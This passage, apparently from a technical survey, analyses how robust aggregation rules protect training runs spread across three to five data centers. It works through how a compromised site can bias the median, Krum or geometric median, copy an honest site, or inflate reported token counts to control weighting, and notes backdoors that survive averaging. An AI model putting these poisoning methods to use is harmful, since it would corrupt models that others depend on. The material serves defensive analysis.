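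In either case, one honest gradient is zero and the other is twice the average. Each differs from the average by the average's length, so G = 0 and B = 1. The three-site case therefore fails once B reaches 1. With more sites, if f of them favor 0, f favor z, and the remaining n − 2f have flat losses, then B² = (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues replace the middle group's flat loss with a shallow one, w²/(2K), which gets shallower as K grows. If f/n is at or above the limit, they can increase K and z together without violating the (G, B) bound, and the error grows without bound. Below the limit, B restricts how shallow the middle loss can be, and G restricts how far apart the two best values can lie. The largest values these restrictions allow give the formula for ε.

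| Sites (n) | Bad sites (f) | B² must be below | Factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) at B = 0 | Same factor at B² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | No guarantee |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

One bad site in three does about a hundred times as much unavoidable damage as one in a hundred. The formula depends only on the share of bad sites, so 20 in 100 produce the same factor as one in five. Small runs do badly because each site is a large share of the total.

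With five sites, preparing for two bad ones instead of one makes the unavoidable error six times larger at B = 0 and reduces the tolerance for differences between sites from B² < 3 to B² < 0.5.

### How close the simple rules come

At three sites, the factor 1/8 makes the theorem's lower bound on the error weaker than it could be. Suppose the sites have losses (μ/2)(w + z)², (μ/2)w² and (μ/2)(w − z)². If the third site is bad, the average loss of the other two is smallest at w = −z/2, and if the first is bad, it is smallest at w = z/2. Whatever w the algorithm returns, the honest sites' average loss is at least μz²/8 above its minimum in one of these cases. The honest gradients differ from their average by μz/2, so G = μz/2 and the unavoidable error is G²/(2μ), four times the theorem's figure for B = 0.

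The median reaches this limit. Allouah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with a rule of constant κ eventually brings the error down to at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²))

as long as κB² is below 1. The median's exact constant at three sites is κ = 1, which gives G²/(2μ) at B = 0. No algorithm can guarantee less.

They knew of no rule that attains the ideal constant f/(n − 2f) in general, but with one bad site the median attains it at three and four sites and the trimmed mean at five. The condition κB² < 1 then becomes B² < 1, 2 and 3 for three, four and five sites, as in the table. An operator with so few sites therefore has nothing to gain by waiting for a better rule of this type, and the remaining error comes from the data.

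### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that the average honest loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, unlike a neural network's loss. The limit still holds if more complicated losses are also allowed, because the bowl-shaped ones remain among them. For losses with many valleys, Allouah and colleagues measure the squared length of the honest gradient at the returned weights instead of the error, and obtain the same formula with 1/4 in place of 1/(8μ).

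The limit is also a worst case. Some training problem with the given G and B is this bad, but a particular run may go much better. Extra assumptions can also lower the limit. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) gets below it by assuming that the honest gradients are not too long at the starting weights. The server shortens the longest updates before aggregating them. With three to five sites and f = 1, it cuts the longest update to the length of the second longest, so a bad update can't be longer than every honest one.

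B is hard to measure, and general formulas for it help little here. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives the worst-case bound B² ≤ 2(L/μ − 1) for convex losses, where L is the largest curvature and μ the smallest. For this bound to guarantee B² < 1, a three-site run would need L/μ below 1.5, meaning the loss curves almost equally in every direction. Five sites with f = 1 would need a ratio below 2.5. Few real training problems come close, so assurance that B is small enough has to come from knowing that the sites' data are similar.

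The limit concerns the loss on the sites' own data, but performance on new data can also suffer. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) studies how much the trained model depends on any single training example, which affects that performance. Its bound contains an extra term of at least √(f/(n − 2f)), and the paper derives a matching lower bound for f from n/3 up to n/2, a range that includes one bad site in three and two in five, but not one in four.

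### An experiment with one digit per worker

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression classifier with ten honest workers, each holding images of a different digit. They added one to nine Byzantine workers, which sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server applied nearest-neighbor mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median.

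All four combinations consistently failed to converge when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. With ten honest workers, four Byzantine ones exceed that limit, at 29% of the total. Convergence therefore required much more than an honest majority. In a three-site run, a single bad site makes up 33%.

Few developers would divide their data so unevenly, and an uneven split alone doesn't determine whether a rule will fail. In a second experiment, seven honest workers each held a single data point for a least-squares problem. Their data also differed as much as possible, but training succeeded against three attackers.

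### When exact recovery is possible

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) showed in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that, for convex, differentiable losses, an algorithm can find the exact best model for the honest sites despite the attackers if and only if the sites have a property called 2f-redundancy. This means that any n − 2f honest sites have the same best weights as all the honest sites together.

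The number 2f arises because the aggregator can count on only n − f sites being honest. If it picks n − f sites to rely on, up to f of those may be bad, which leaves as few as n − 2f honest ones. With f = 1, the condition has a simple meaning for each small run:

- At three sites, each honest site's data must be enough to find the best model alone.
- At four sites, any two honest sites must be enough.
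- At five sites, any three must be enough. If f = 2, each site must again be enough alone.

The three-site example with the flat loss fails this test, because site 2 can't determine the weight without help.

Liu and colleagues relax the condition by letting the best weights move by up to ε when any f sites are dropped from a group of n − f. An algorithm can then guarantee a model within 2ε of the best one. No algorithm can guarantee a distance of ε unless this relaxed condition holds.

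Their method for reaching 2ε requires every site to send its complete loss function, which in practice means its data. With three sites, the aggregator would train six models, one for each site and one for each pair of sites. It would measure the distance from each pair's model to the models of the two sites in that pair, and take the larger of the two distances. It would then return the pair's model for which this larger distance is smallest. Liu and colleagues say this requires too much computation to be practical. A company able to train six models in one place would also have no reason to spread training over three sites.

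### Returning several models

If honest sites may be in the minority, an algorithm can still be useful if it returns more than one answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops this idea, called list-decodable learning, and credits it to earlier work on clustering. The algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a chosen error. If a share α of the data is genuine, the aim is to keep m near 1/α, or at least to stop it growing much faster than 1/α.

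The swap argument motivates list decoding. Half of the data may be real and the other half an identical copy shifted far to one side. Nobody can tell which half is real, but a list with one answer for each half contains the right one. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) lists ten later papers that design list-decoding algorithms for basic statistical problems.

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training across many devices. The server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it picks one model and one participant at random, and the participant trains that model a little further. The server adds the result to the list, and every participant votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data. The server then drops the model with the fewest votes. If a share γ of the participants is honest, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down, so if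 half the participants are honest, the list must hold at least two models.

The voting step works with two sites. There are three candidates and only two votes, so at least one candidate receives none, and the honest site's choice survives. The convergence theorem is less helpful because it assumes bowl-shaped losses and data from a single source, and it needs enough participants to make a failed vote unlikely. Liu and colleagues bound the chance of failure by δ per round. Even if sites judge the models perfectly, δ can't be below about 0.51 with two participants, and the theorem guarantees nothing after the second round.

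The method would also waste most of the computing in a two-site run. Only one site trains at a time, and the chance of picking both the better model and the honest site is one in four. Training a separate model at each site would also produce a list of two models and would give the honest site's model four times as much computing, but it would lose the benefit of combining the sites.

Someone still has to choose a model from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of verified data points needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a short list needs very few. That estimate applies to models that differ measurably on ordinary data. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret trigger phrase could score as well on that data as the uncorrupted one.

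### Shuffled data remove much of the problem

Hospitals that train together can't exchange patient records, so their data stay different. A company that owns all its training data can shuffle it and give each site a random share, which makes the sites' data similar.

Suppose each site receives N examples, and the gradient of a single example varies around the overall gradient with variance v. The gradient over all of a site's examples then varies around the overall gradient with a variance of only about v/N. With billions of examples this variance is tiny, so G and B are both close to zero. For three or more sites, the unavoidable error in the theorem almost disappears and the breakdown point returns to nearly 1/2, so five sites can again withstand two bad ones. Liu and colleagues note that 2f-redundancy also holds if every site's data come from the same distribution.

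Shuffling doesn't protect a two-site run from a Byzantine site, because an aggregator that receives two different updates can't tell which is right, even if two honest sites would have sent identical ones.

Nor does it remove the noise. A site calculates its gradient from one batch at a time, and no two batches are alike. As Allouah and colleagues point out, this noise is all that an attacker can exploit if the sites' data have the same distribution. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much it matters. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one site's gradient. In the long run, their bound on the average squared length of the honest gradient settles at about

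κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

With perfectly shuffled data and the median at three sites, this is σ². An attacker may therefore be able to stall training once the true gradient is about as large as the noise in a single site's batch. Larger batches delay this, since a batch ten times as large has a tenth of the variance, but the true gradient also shrinks as training proceeds.

Momentum at each site is a better remedy. Each site sends a running average of its gradients,

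mᵢ = β · (previous mᵢ) + (1 − β) · gᵢ

and the noise in successive batches partly cancels. If the true gradient stays constant and β is 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of its original value. Ruan and colleagues proved that suitable momentum removes the σ² term from the long-run error. It leaves the G² term in place, because a running average of gradients that always point in different directions still points in a different direction.

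Their experiments on handwritten digits, with 17 workers and no attackers, separated the two effects. When the workers had similar data but used batches of a single image, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum made them do about as well. When the workers' data differed greatly and the batches were larger, the robust rules still did worse, and momentum made almost no difference. The accompanying lower bounds are weaker evidence than the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, because they show only that some rule with a given κ suffers these errors, while the earlier theorem covers every algorithm.

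To reduce noise this way, the aggregator must know which site sent what from one round to the next. Gaucher and colleagues note that, with noisy gradients from identical data, an algorithm can't achieve the best possible error unless it keeps track of the senders. An attacker on the link who could swap the sites' names would disrupt this tracking, so a robust rule needs authentication to achieve that error.

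A developer could remove the noise as well by giving all three sites the same batch in every round. Honest updates would then match, apart from small rounding differences, and the aggregator could take whichever result two sites agreed on. But the three sites together would process only as much distinct data per round as one site.

Long local training is harder to analyze. The (G, B) bound compares gradients at the same weights, but sites that train alone for a hundred steps have different weights after the first step. If the true gradient were constant, the shared movement over H steps would grow in proportion to H and the random part only in proportion to √H, so the sites would agree more closely, in relative terms, after a hundred steps than after one. But real losses curve, so small early differences between sites change the gradients they calculate later.

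Allouah and colleagues' lower bound still applies because it covers any distributed algorithm, but the upper bounds don't carry over to outer gradients. The operator can rely only on the (f, κ) inequality, which holds for vectors of any kind. It limits the error in a single round, but an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round can make the errors add up.

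## Who counts as a participant, the site or the machine?

If each site gets one vote, n never exceeds five. But a site holds thousands of accelerators, usually divided into many replicas (complete copies of the model, each training on its own batches). *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists 128 replicas for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. If three sites run 64 replicas each, an operator could treat the run as having 192 participants instead of three.

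### Counting replicas doesn't help against an intruder

An intruder with an administrator's password for one site can reach all 64 of its replicas, and so can an attacker who tampered with the machines before they arrived. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) mentions malicious firmware and backdoors in the hardware or software supply chain.

To survive the loss of one site, the operator must therefore set f, the maximum number of bad participants, to 64. The error constant κ is then at least 64/(192 − 128) = 1, the same bound as for one bad site in three.

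Counting replicas instead of sites makes the attack stronger. Suppose the data are perfectly shuffled, so honest replicas differ only by the noise in their batches, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the 64 bad replicas all send huge values for one weight, the median of the 192 values lies three quarters of the way up the 128 honest ones, about 0.67s above their center. If each site instead averages its own replicas first, the standard deviation of a site's value falls to s/8. The median of the three sites then misses the honest average by at most half the gap between the two honest sites, which is about 0.07s on average. Counting by replica therefore makes the attack almost ten times as effective.

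A large n can be misleading, as Krum's 2017 condition shows. The condition requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which fails when one of three sites is bad but holds when 64 of 192 replicas are bad. But with 192 replicas the noise factor η rises to about 131, so the noise in one replica's gradient must stay below 0.8% of the gradient's length. The limit is 24% with one bad site in five, and a site's gradient is also less noisy than a replica's.

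### One bad machine

The objection holds for broken hardware. Wang cites reports from ByteDance that machines normally fail independently and that only one or two are typically faulty in a 9,600-GPU job, so f is tiny compared with n in this case.

Silent data corruptions, in which a chip returns a wrong number without any error signal, are the hardest faults to find. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. Most of the errors in gradients were fairly small, but they could still change the final weights or cause spikes in the loss. During the training run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected corruption, and 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption, which is about one step in 6,700 overall.

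A rule configured to tolerate 64 bad replicas handles a single faulty one poorly. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if an operator configures a rule for f̂ bad participants and only f are bad, κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 192 replicas and one faulty, κ is at least 0.5 for a rule configured for 64 and at least 0.005 for a rule configured for one.

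Inside a site, the operator can also compare machines' outputs exactly. Wang's system, SCOUT, sends one machine's input and random-number state to its counterparts in the other replicas. Each machine runs the same layer and reduces the output to a 64-bit fingerprint. Healthy machines produce identical fingerprints, so if a strict majority match, the operator can identify a machine that differs as faulty. With only two machines, as with two sites, the operator can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is faulty.

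Giving every site the same batch would waste most of the computing, but these checks are brief. Wang estimates that replaying one layer of a 50-layer model every 20 steps, with three versions of the input, adds 0.3% overhead.

SCOUT is meant for faults, and Wang says that it isn't Byzantine agreement. An intruder could let a machine answer every replay correctly and corrupt only its real updates. If most of the machines have the same fault, the majority is wrong.

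### A rule inside each site and another between them

Since machines and sites fail differently, a training run can use a separate rule for each. Every site first combines the results from its own replicas with a rule designed to tolerate a few bad machines, and the aggregator then takes the median of the sites' results.

Two-level aggregation is established, but earlier versions formed the groups at random. *DETOX* (2019) gives every machine in a group the same data, takes the majority answer within each group, and applies robust rules to the groups' answers. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) takes a plain average within each group, so that the server never sees an individual update, and applies a robust rule across groups. Random grouping spreads attackers across the groups, but when each group is a site, an intruder may control every machine in it.

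Taking a median within each site and then across sites is weaker than a single median over all replicas when an attacker holds half the replicas at each of two sites. With three sites of 64 replicas each, the attacker needs only 64 replicas in all to set the two-level result, while a single median over all 192 would take 96. The two-level version is better if the attacker takes one whole site.

The inner rule also runs on the site's own machines, so an intruder who controls the site can skip it and send anything. The rule between sites is then the only defense. In a two-site run that outer rule is useless, but the inner rule still catches a bad machine.

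### One large site and two small ones

Suppose one site supplies 60% of the computing, similar to Frontier's share of the three-supercomputer run, and two others supply 20% each. If the sites run 60, 20 and 20 replicas and each replica has a vote, the large site has a majority, and no aggregation rule can protect the run if that site is compromised.

*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) develops weighted rules for participants that contribute unequally. Its weighted median sorts the values, adds up their weights in that order, and returns the value at which the running total passes half the total weight. The guarantee holds as long as the bad participants have less than half the total weight.

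Suppose the large site has 60% of the weight and sends 1.0, while two small sites have 20% each and send 0.8 and 1.3. In sorted order, the running total is 20% at 0.8 and 80% at 1.0, so the weighted median is 1.0. It would still be the large site's value if that were the lowest or the highest of the three. The same is true for every model parameter, so the rule copies the large site's update. The weighted geometric median does too, because the large site's pull of 60 always exceeds the small sites' combined pull of at most 40. The small sites' work is therefore wasted even if every site is honest, and if the large site is compromised, its operator controls the model completely.

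Giving each site one vote restores the protection against any single bad site but wastes much of the large site's work. With shuffled data and bell-shaped noise, the median of the three has 1.55 times the variance of the properly weighted average, which is equivalent to losing 35% of the data. The weighted median is equivalent to losing 40% and gives no protection against the large site.

With three sites, there is no compromise between counting sites and counting machines. If no site has more than half the weight, any two together do, so the weighted median is always the middle of the three values. Weights become useful with more sites. With shares of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15%, a weighted median withstands the failure of either the large site or any three of the small ones.

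The weights also have to be accurate. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021), in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, point out that earlier work either ignored unequal shares or assumed the server already knew them. *Federated Learning* (2021) warns that a participant that reports its own share can lie.

### Decoupled DiLoCo as a test case

Google built Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training through hardware failures, and its design doesn't account for malicious behavior. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains independently. A central aggregator, called the "syncer", collects one piece of the model at a time from the learners, merges their versions and sends the merged piece back.

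This layout suits a robust rule because the syncer gets each learner's weights separately. However, the syncer would need to compare the individual values, and its parts currently sum them. The other choices are harder to reconcile with robustness.

The 12-billion-parameter run had eight learners in four US regions: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. To tolerate a compromise of the West, an aggregation rule that treats each learner as a participant needs f = 3 out of 8, and its κ can't be below 3/2. If the syncer first merges the learners in each region, the rule needs f = 1 out of 4, and the lower bound on κ falls to 1/2.

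The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, which is 1 by default. It then uses any spare time to wait for more. When only one learner reports, every aggregation rule returns that learner's update. In a test with eight learners on two generations of chips, the syncer usually merged one learner at a time when the quorum was 1 and there was no extra waiting time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports an average text score of 51.4 for that setting, 55.3 with the waiting time, and 54.4 when the syncer waited for all eight. Waiting for all eight cut useful computing time to 84%.

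A majority of those that report in each round must be honest. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) applies this condition to the clients selected each time. To tolerate one bad region, the syncer must therefore receive reports from three different regions. Reports from three learners aren't enough, because all three could be in the West. Under this quorum, a compromised site can halt a three-site run by staying silent, whereas a four-site run can continue with the other three.

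**The weights.** The syncer weights each learner by

tokens × (tokens / steps)

and the learners report both counts themselves. Doubling the reported tokens quadruples the weight. If eight learners did equal work, one of them could get a majority by claiming 2.7 times its true token count. It could also leave the token count alone and report one step instead of 24, which would give it 77% of the total.

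A weighted median would not protect against such a learner. The syncer would have to take the counts from a trusted record of the data each learner received. With a fixed batch size, the number of steps can be calculated from the number of tokens. Even true counts can give one site more than half the total weight, so the operator would also have to cap each site's share below half.

**Lengths and directions.** For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths of the outer gradients separately from their directions:

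merged update = (average length) × (average direction, rescaled to length 1)

Google chose this because the learners' outer gradients are nearly at right angles. A plain average of eight such vectors is about a third as long as each one, so the outer optimizer would need new settings whenever the number of learners changed.

This merge limits an attacker's influence on the direction, since a long vector counts no more than a short one. With equal weights and outer gradients at right angles, one bad learner in eight can turn the merged direction by at most 22 degrees, and one bad site in three by at most 45. The merge does not limit the attacker's influence on the length. If seven learners send vectors of length 1 and the eighth sends one of length 100, the merged update has length 13.4. Taking the median of the lengths would fix this, but one attacker among three sites could still turn the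 direction by up to 30 degrees when the two honest sites agree exactly. A robust rule must return their shared update in that case.

The embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors, is aggregated with a plain weighted average, so a single learner can still set the result to anything.

The right angles also weaken every robust rule. If the honest outer gradients have equal length and are exactly at right angles, then with f = 1 even the smallest possible κ allows an error as large as the honest average, at any n, so a merged update of zero would satisfy the guarantee. A real attack may do much less damage, but the general theory can't rule this out for outer gradients like those that Google observed.

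### When sites hold different layers

Aggregation rules can't be used when each site holds different layers of the model, because there is only one version of each update and nothing to compare it with. In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, each site passes activations (its intermediate results) forward to the next layers and gradients back to the previous ones.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, check the messages instead. Trusted "verifier" machines sit between the stages of the pipeline and keep a running average of what the replicas of each stage send:

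new average = β · (old average) + (1 − β) · (mean over the replicas)

The verifier measures how far each message lies from this average, using four distances, and flags any message that is unusually far. It adjusts the threshold during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. Five violations lead to a ban, and a single extreme violation leads to an immediate ban.

When Dolatabadi and colleagues ignored history and compared messages only with the current mean, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25 instead of 3.83.

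Dolatabadi and colleagues' main experiments used 16 stages, each with eight replicas, two of them malicious. When the malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, the loss was 11.8 without the checks and 3.81 with them, about the same as in a run without attackers. The checks missed every worker that flipped the signs of the gradients it passed back, and the loss ended between 3.89 and 3.99. The team aimed to stop attackers from disrupting training, and left the problem of hidden backdoors to other work.

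Their method still requires an honest majority, now within each stage. It also needs honest workers for the first and last layers and for an initial period of about 1,000 steps. A lemma gives the number of malicious workers that a run can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. For 16 stages of eight replicas and a 1% chance of failure, that number is about −23, so the lemma provides no guarantee at this size.

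With a few sites, the assignment isn't random. If each of four data centers holds a quarter of the layers, one compromised site controls every replica of its stage. A verifier could still notice a sudden change, but the site could shift its outputs slowly enough that the running average moves with them. To check such a site properly, another site would have to repeat its work. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that duplicating all the work halves training speed, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483. If the two copies disagree, the verifier can't tell which site is correct without a third.

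## How much can a compromised site still do under a working rule?

When one of three sites is compromised, the median for each weight always lies between the two honest values, but the attacker can choose where. Any value the attacker submits within that range becomes the median, and if the submitted value is outside the range, the median is the nearer honest value.

Suppose again that the honest sites send 0.9 and 1.1, so the correct result is 1.0. The attacker can make the result 1.1 by sending either 1.11 or a million, so a filter for extreme values wouldn't help. The attacker also doesn't need to see the honest updates, because any sufficiently high value produces the upper end of the interval.

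### The shift in one round

The width of the interval depends on how much the honest sites disagree. Suppose their data are perfectly shuffled, so that the honest values for a weight form a bell curve around the true gradient with standard deviation σ. In this section, σ describes the noise in a single weight, not in a whole update. Suppose also that the attacker always pushes upward.

With three sites, the median is then the higher of the two honest values, which exceeds their average by half the gap between them. The difference between two independent normal values has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and a normal value with mean zero has an average size of √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected shift is therefore

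½ · √2 · σ · √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

For more sites, the calculation requires expected order statistics, the average values of random draws at each rank after sorting. For three normal draws, these are −0.846σ, 0 and 0.846σ. For four, they are −1.029σ, −0.297σ, 0.297σ and 1.029σ. At four sites, the median averages the top two honest values, giving 0.846σ/2, or 0.42σ. At five, it is the second-highest of the four honest values, 0.30σ. The trimmed mean at five sites drops the bad value and the lowest honest one and averages the other three, giving 1.029σ/3, or 0.34σ.

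| Sites | Bad sites | Rule | Shift per round | Shift after 100 rounds | Noise of the honest average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Median | 0.56σ | 56σ | 7.1σ |
| 4 | 1 | Median | 0.42σ | 42σ | 5.8σ |
| 5 | 1 | Median | 0.30σ | 30σ | 5.0σ |
| 5 | 1 | Trimmed mean | 0.34σ | 34σ | 5.0σ |
| 5 | 2 | Median | 0.85σ | 85σ | 5.8σ |

With five sites, the trimmed mean has a better worst-case constant, but the median does slightly better against this attack when the noise is normally distributed. The highest honest value pulls the trimmed mean upward but doesn't affect the median. Adding a second bad site nearly triples the median's shift.

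### One hundred rounds

The shift is hard to notice in any single round. With three sites, the average of the two honest values has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, so a shift of 0.56σ looks like ordinary noise.

But noise changes direction from round to round and partly cancels, while the attacker can push the same way every time. Over T rounds, a constant bias grows in proportion to T, and independent noise only in proportion to √T. After 100 rounds with three sites, the bias totals 56σ, against about 7σ of noise. The distance that the weight moves is each total times the learning rate. In every row of the table, the bias overtakes the noise within three rounds.

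In a DiLoCo run, σ would be the standard deviation of an outer gradient. If each site trains for 100 steps between exchanges, 100 rounds amount to 10,000 training steps.

As a weight drifts away from its best value, the true gradient grows until it cancels the bias. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ, the weight settles 0.56σ/μ from its best value under the three-site median, and the extra loss is σ²/(2πμ), or about 0.16σ²/μ. The weight drifts further when the loss is flatter, so a weight that hardly affects the loss on ordinary data could drift for the whole run. Earlier work cited in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) found that a single malicious client can plant a hidden behavior that survives averaging.

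### Millions of weights at once

A real update has millions or billions of entries, and the attacker chooses which way to push each one. With d weights, the expected shifts combine into a vector of length 0.56σ√d. Because honest noise is uncoordinated, the noise of the honest average along any direction fixed in advance is still 0.71σ, however large d is. With a million weights, the attacker can shift the update by 564σ along a chosen direction in one round, about 800 times the noise in that direction.

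The largest such shift requires small changes to all the weights. The attacker can cancel or reverse the expected update only for weights whose true gradient is smaller than 0.56σ. Early in training many gradients may be larger than that, but they shrink as the model improves.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved an error bound proportional to d for the median with bucketing. They suspected that the factor of d came from how they measured noise. The worst-case constant of the plain median at three sites has no factor of d.

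Rules that compare whole vectors, such as the geometric median, let an attacker concentrate the shift in a single weight. Suppose the attacker at one of three sites sends an update that is normal except for one enormous entry. The coordinate-wise median keeps that entry between the two honest values. The geometric median moves toward the bad update until the lines from it to the two honest updates are 120 degrees apart. If each honest update has independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d weights, the affected weight shifts by about 0.41σ√d, or 408σ for a million weights. The two rules have the same worst-case constant at three sites, but only the coordinate-wise median limits the shift in each weight to the range of the honest values.

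A compromised site can do even more damage under Krum. When the number of weights, d, is large, honest updates lie about σ√d from the true gradient and 1.41σ√d from each other. An attacker who can estimate the true gradient can send that estimate plus a shift of up to σ√d in any direction, and the bad update will be closer to each honest update than the honest ones are to each other. With five sites and f = 1, Krum then selects the bad update. For a million weights, the shift could be almost 1,000σ in a single weight. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes the same weakness, that a large change to one parameter barely affects the distance between long vectors.

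### Rules that ignore earlier rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that such biases can defeat a whole class of rules. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose result stays the same if someone reshuffles the sites' names in every round. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all belong to this class because they use only the current updates. For some bowl-shaped problems, such an algorithm is left with an error of at least the order of

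δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of bad participants and σ² is now the noise variance of a whole gradient. More rounds don't remove this error.

The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) bad participants after t rounds. That is four in the first round and 23 by round 100, so the theorem doesn't apply to a run with one or two bad sites.

Its proof can be adapted to three sites, but the result is weaker. The adapted proof compares two runs. In the first, all the sites are honest, and each has a small probability p of sending a rare large gradient, which is part of the true average. In the second, honest sites never send that value, and one bad site fakes it whenever it would have appeared. An aggregator that ignores which site sent each gradient can't distinguish the runs as long as the rare value never appears at two sites in the same round, because a single bad site can fake only one per round.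 The chance of no such overlap is 50% over 100 rounds if p is about 4.9%, and over 10,000 rounds if p is about 0.5%. The unavoidable error is proportional to p, so in this version it shrinks as the run gets longer.

This leaves open whether a better memoryless rule exists for three sites. It follows from the order statistics that the attacker can shift the median by 0.56σ in every round.

### Momentum applied by each site

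To counter this, Karimireddy and colleagues propose combining worker momentum, the running average of each site's gradients introduced earlier, with a robust rule such as centered clipping. Momentum reduces the noise in the honest messages, which narrows the interval available to the attacker and makes a bias that always points the same way easier to distinguish from noise.

With a momentum coefficient β, the noise variance falls by a factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β) once the running average has settled. The effect on the three-site median is large:

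| Momentum β | Noise in one site's message | Shift per round | Shift over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.56σ | 56σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.13σ | 13σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 0.04σ | 4σ |

Momentum spreads each gradient over many rounds but doesn't reduce the accumulated noise, which is still about 7σ over 100 rounds. With β = 0.99, the bias is therefore smaller than the noise over that period. The bias exceeds the noise after about 310 rounds, so a longer run needs stronger momentum. In the theorem, 1 − β is therefore proportional to 1/√T, so it halves when the run is four times as long. The squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the run, then shrinks at a rate of 1/√T despite the attacker.

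Each site has to apply this momentum before the aggregation rule runs. DiLoCo's usual Nesterov momentum is applied after aggregation, when the merged update already contains the bias.

**Does the proof cover three to five sites?** The proof for centered clipping doesn't, but the momentum theorem also accepts any other rule whose expected squared error is at most

c · δ · ρ²

where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates and c is a constant. At three sites, the median's squared error is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the honest updates. With δ = 1/3, that gives c = 0.75. The same calculation gives c = 0.67 for the median at four sites and 0.63 for the trimmed mean at five. For centered clipping, the published constant is 4,000. So the theorem does cover these small runs if the operator replaces centered clipping with the median or trimmed mean.

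*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proves convergence for several rules when fewer than half the sites are compromised. It measures a rule by λ, the largest possible error divided by the greatest distance between any two honest updates. The published λ for the median at three sites is 2.1, but the true value is 1/2, the lowest possible for any rule. Substituting 1/2 makes the main term of the convergence bound about four times smaller. The bound contains constants as large as 6,912, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many rounds a real run would need.

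Both proofs also assume that honest sites send unbiased gradients of the same smooth loss, with limited noise. A small run comes close to meeting these assumptions if the company shuffles its data and exchanges gradients at every step. Outer gradients don't meet them, because the sites calculate most of their gradients at different weights.

The bad sites must also stay the same throughout the run. This assumption is reasonable if an attacker controls one data center, but not if an intruder moves from site to site. An attacker who takes over a new site can send any momentum vector, regardless of what the site sent before. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those that use history, if the bad sites change every round.

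### Copying an honest site

Momentum does not reduce lasting differences between the sites' data, which produce the error floor described earlier. *ProDiGy* (2025) notes that these differences make bad updates increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones. If an attacker copies an honest site's updates, the two sites' updates are indistinguishable. In a three-site run, this copying also cancels the other honest site's influence.

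If the attacker copies site 1 in every round, the model never learns from site 2's data. When the data is shuffled across sites, the attack only removes the noise reduction from averaging two sites. The harm would be much greater if site 2 held most of the code or all the text in one language.

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues tested this "mimic" attack on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them compromised. When all workers had similar data, every rule scored between 90% and 93%. When the workers held different digits, the median fell to 64% and Krum to 37%, while the plain average still reached 93%. The median and Krum did worse because the attack contains no unusual values to remove, and they gave too little weight to some honest workers. Centered clipping, which doesn't discard whole updates, reached 92%.

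### Why a standard attack can be too weak with few sites

Many papers test their rules with the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, in which the bad workers shift each weight by z standard deviations from the mean. To choose z, the attack first counts how many honest workers must lie beyond the bad value for that value to become the median:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where m is the number of bad workers and the brackets mean rounding down. It then takes the largest z for which the share of a bell curve below z is less than (n − s)/n.

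Under the formula in the first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper, s is 2 and z is 1.75 when 24 of 50 workers are bad. With one bad site, z is 0.43 at three sites, 0 at four and 0.25 at five, so the bad site has no room to deviate at four sites but some at three and five.

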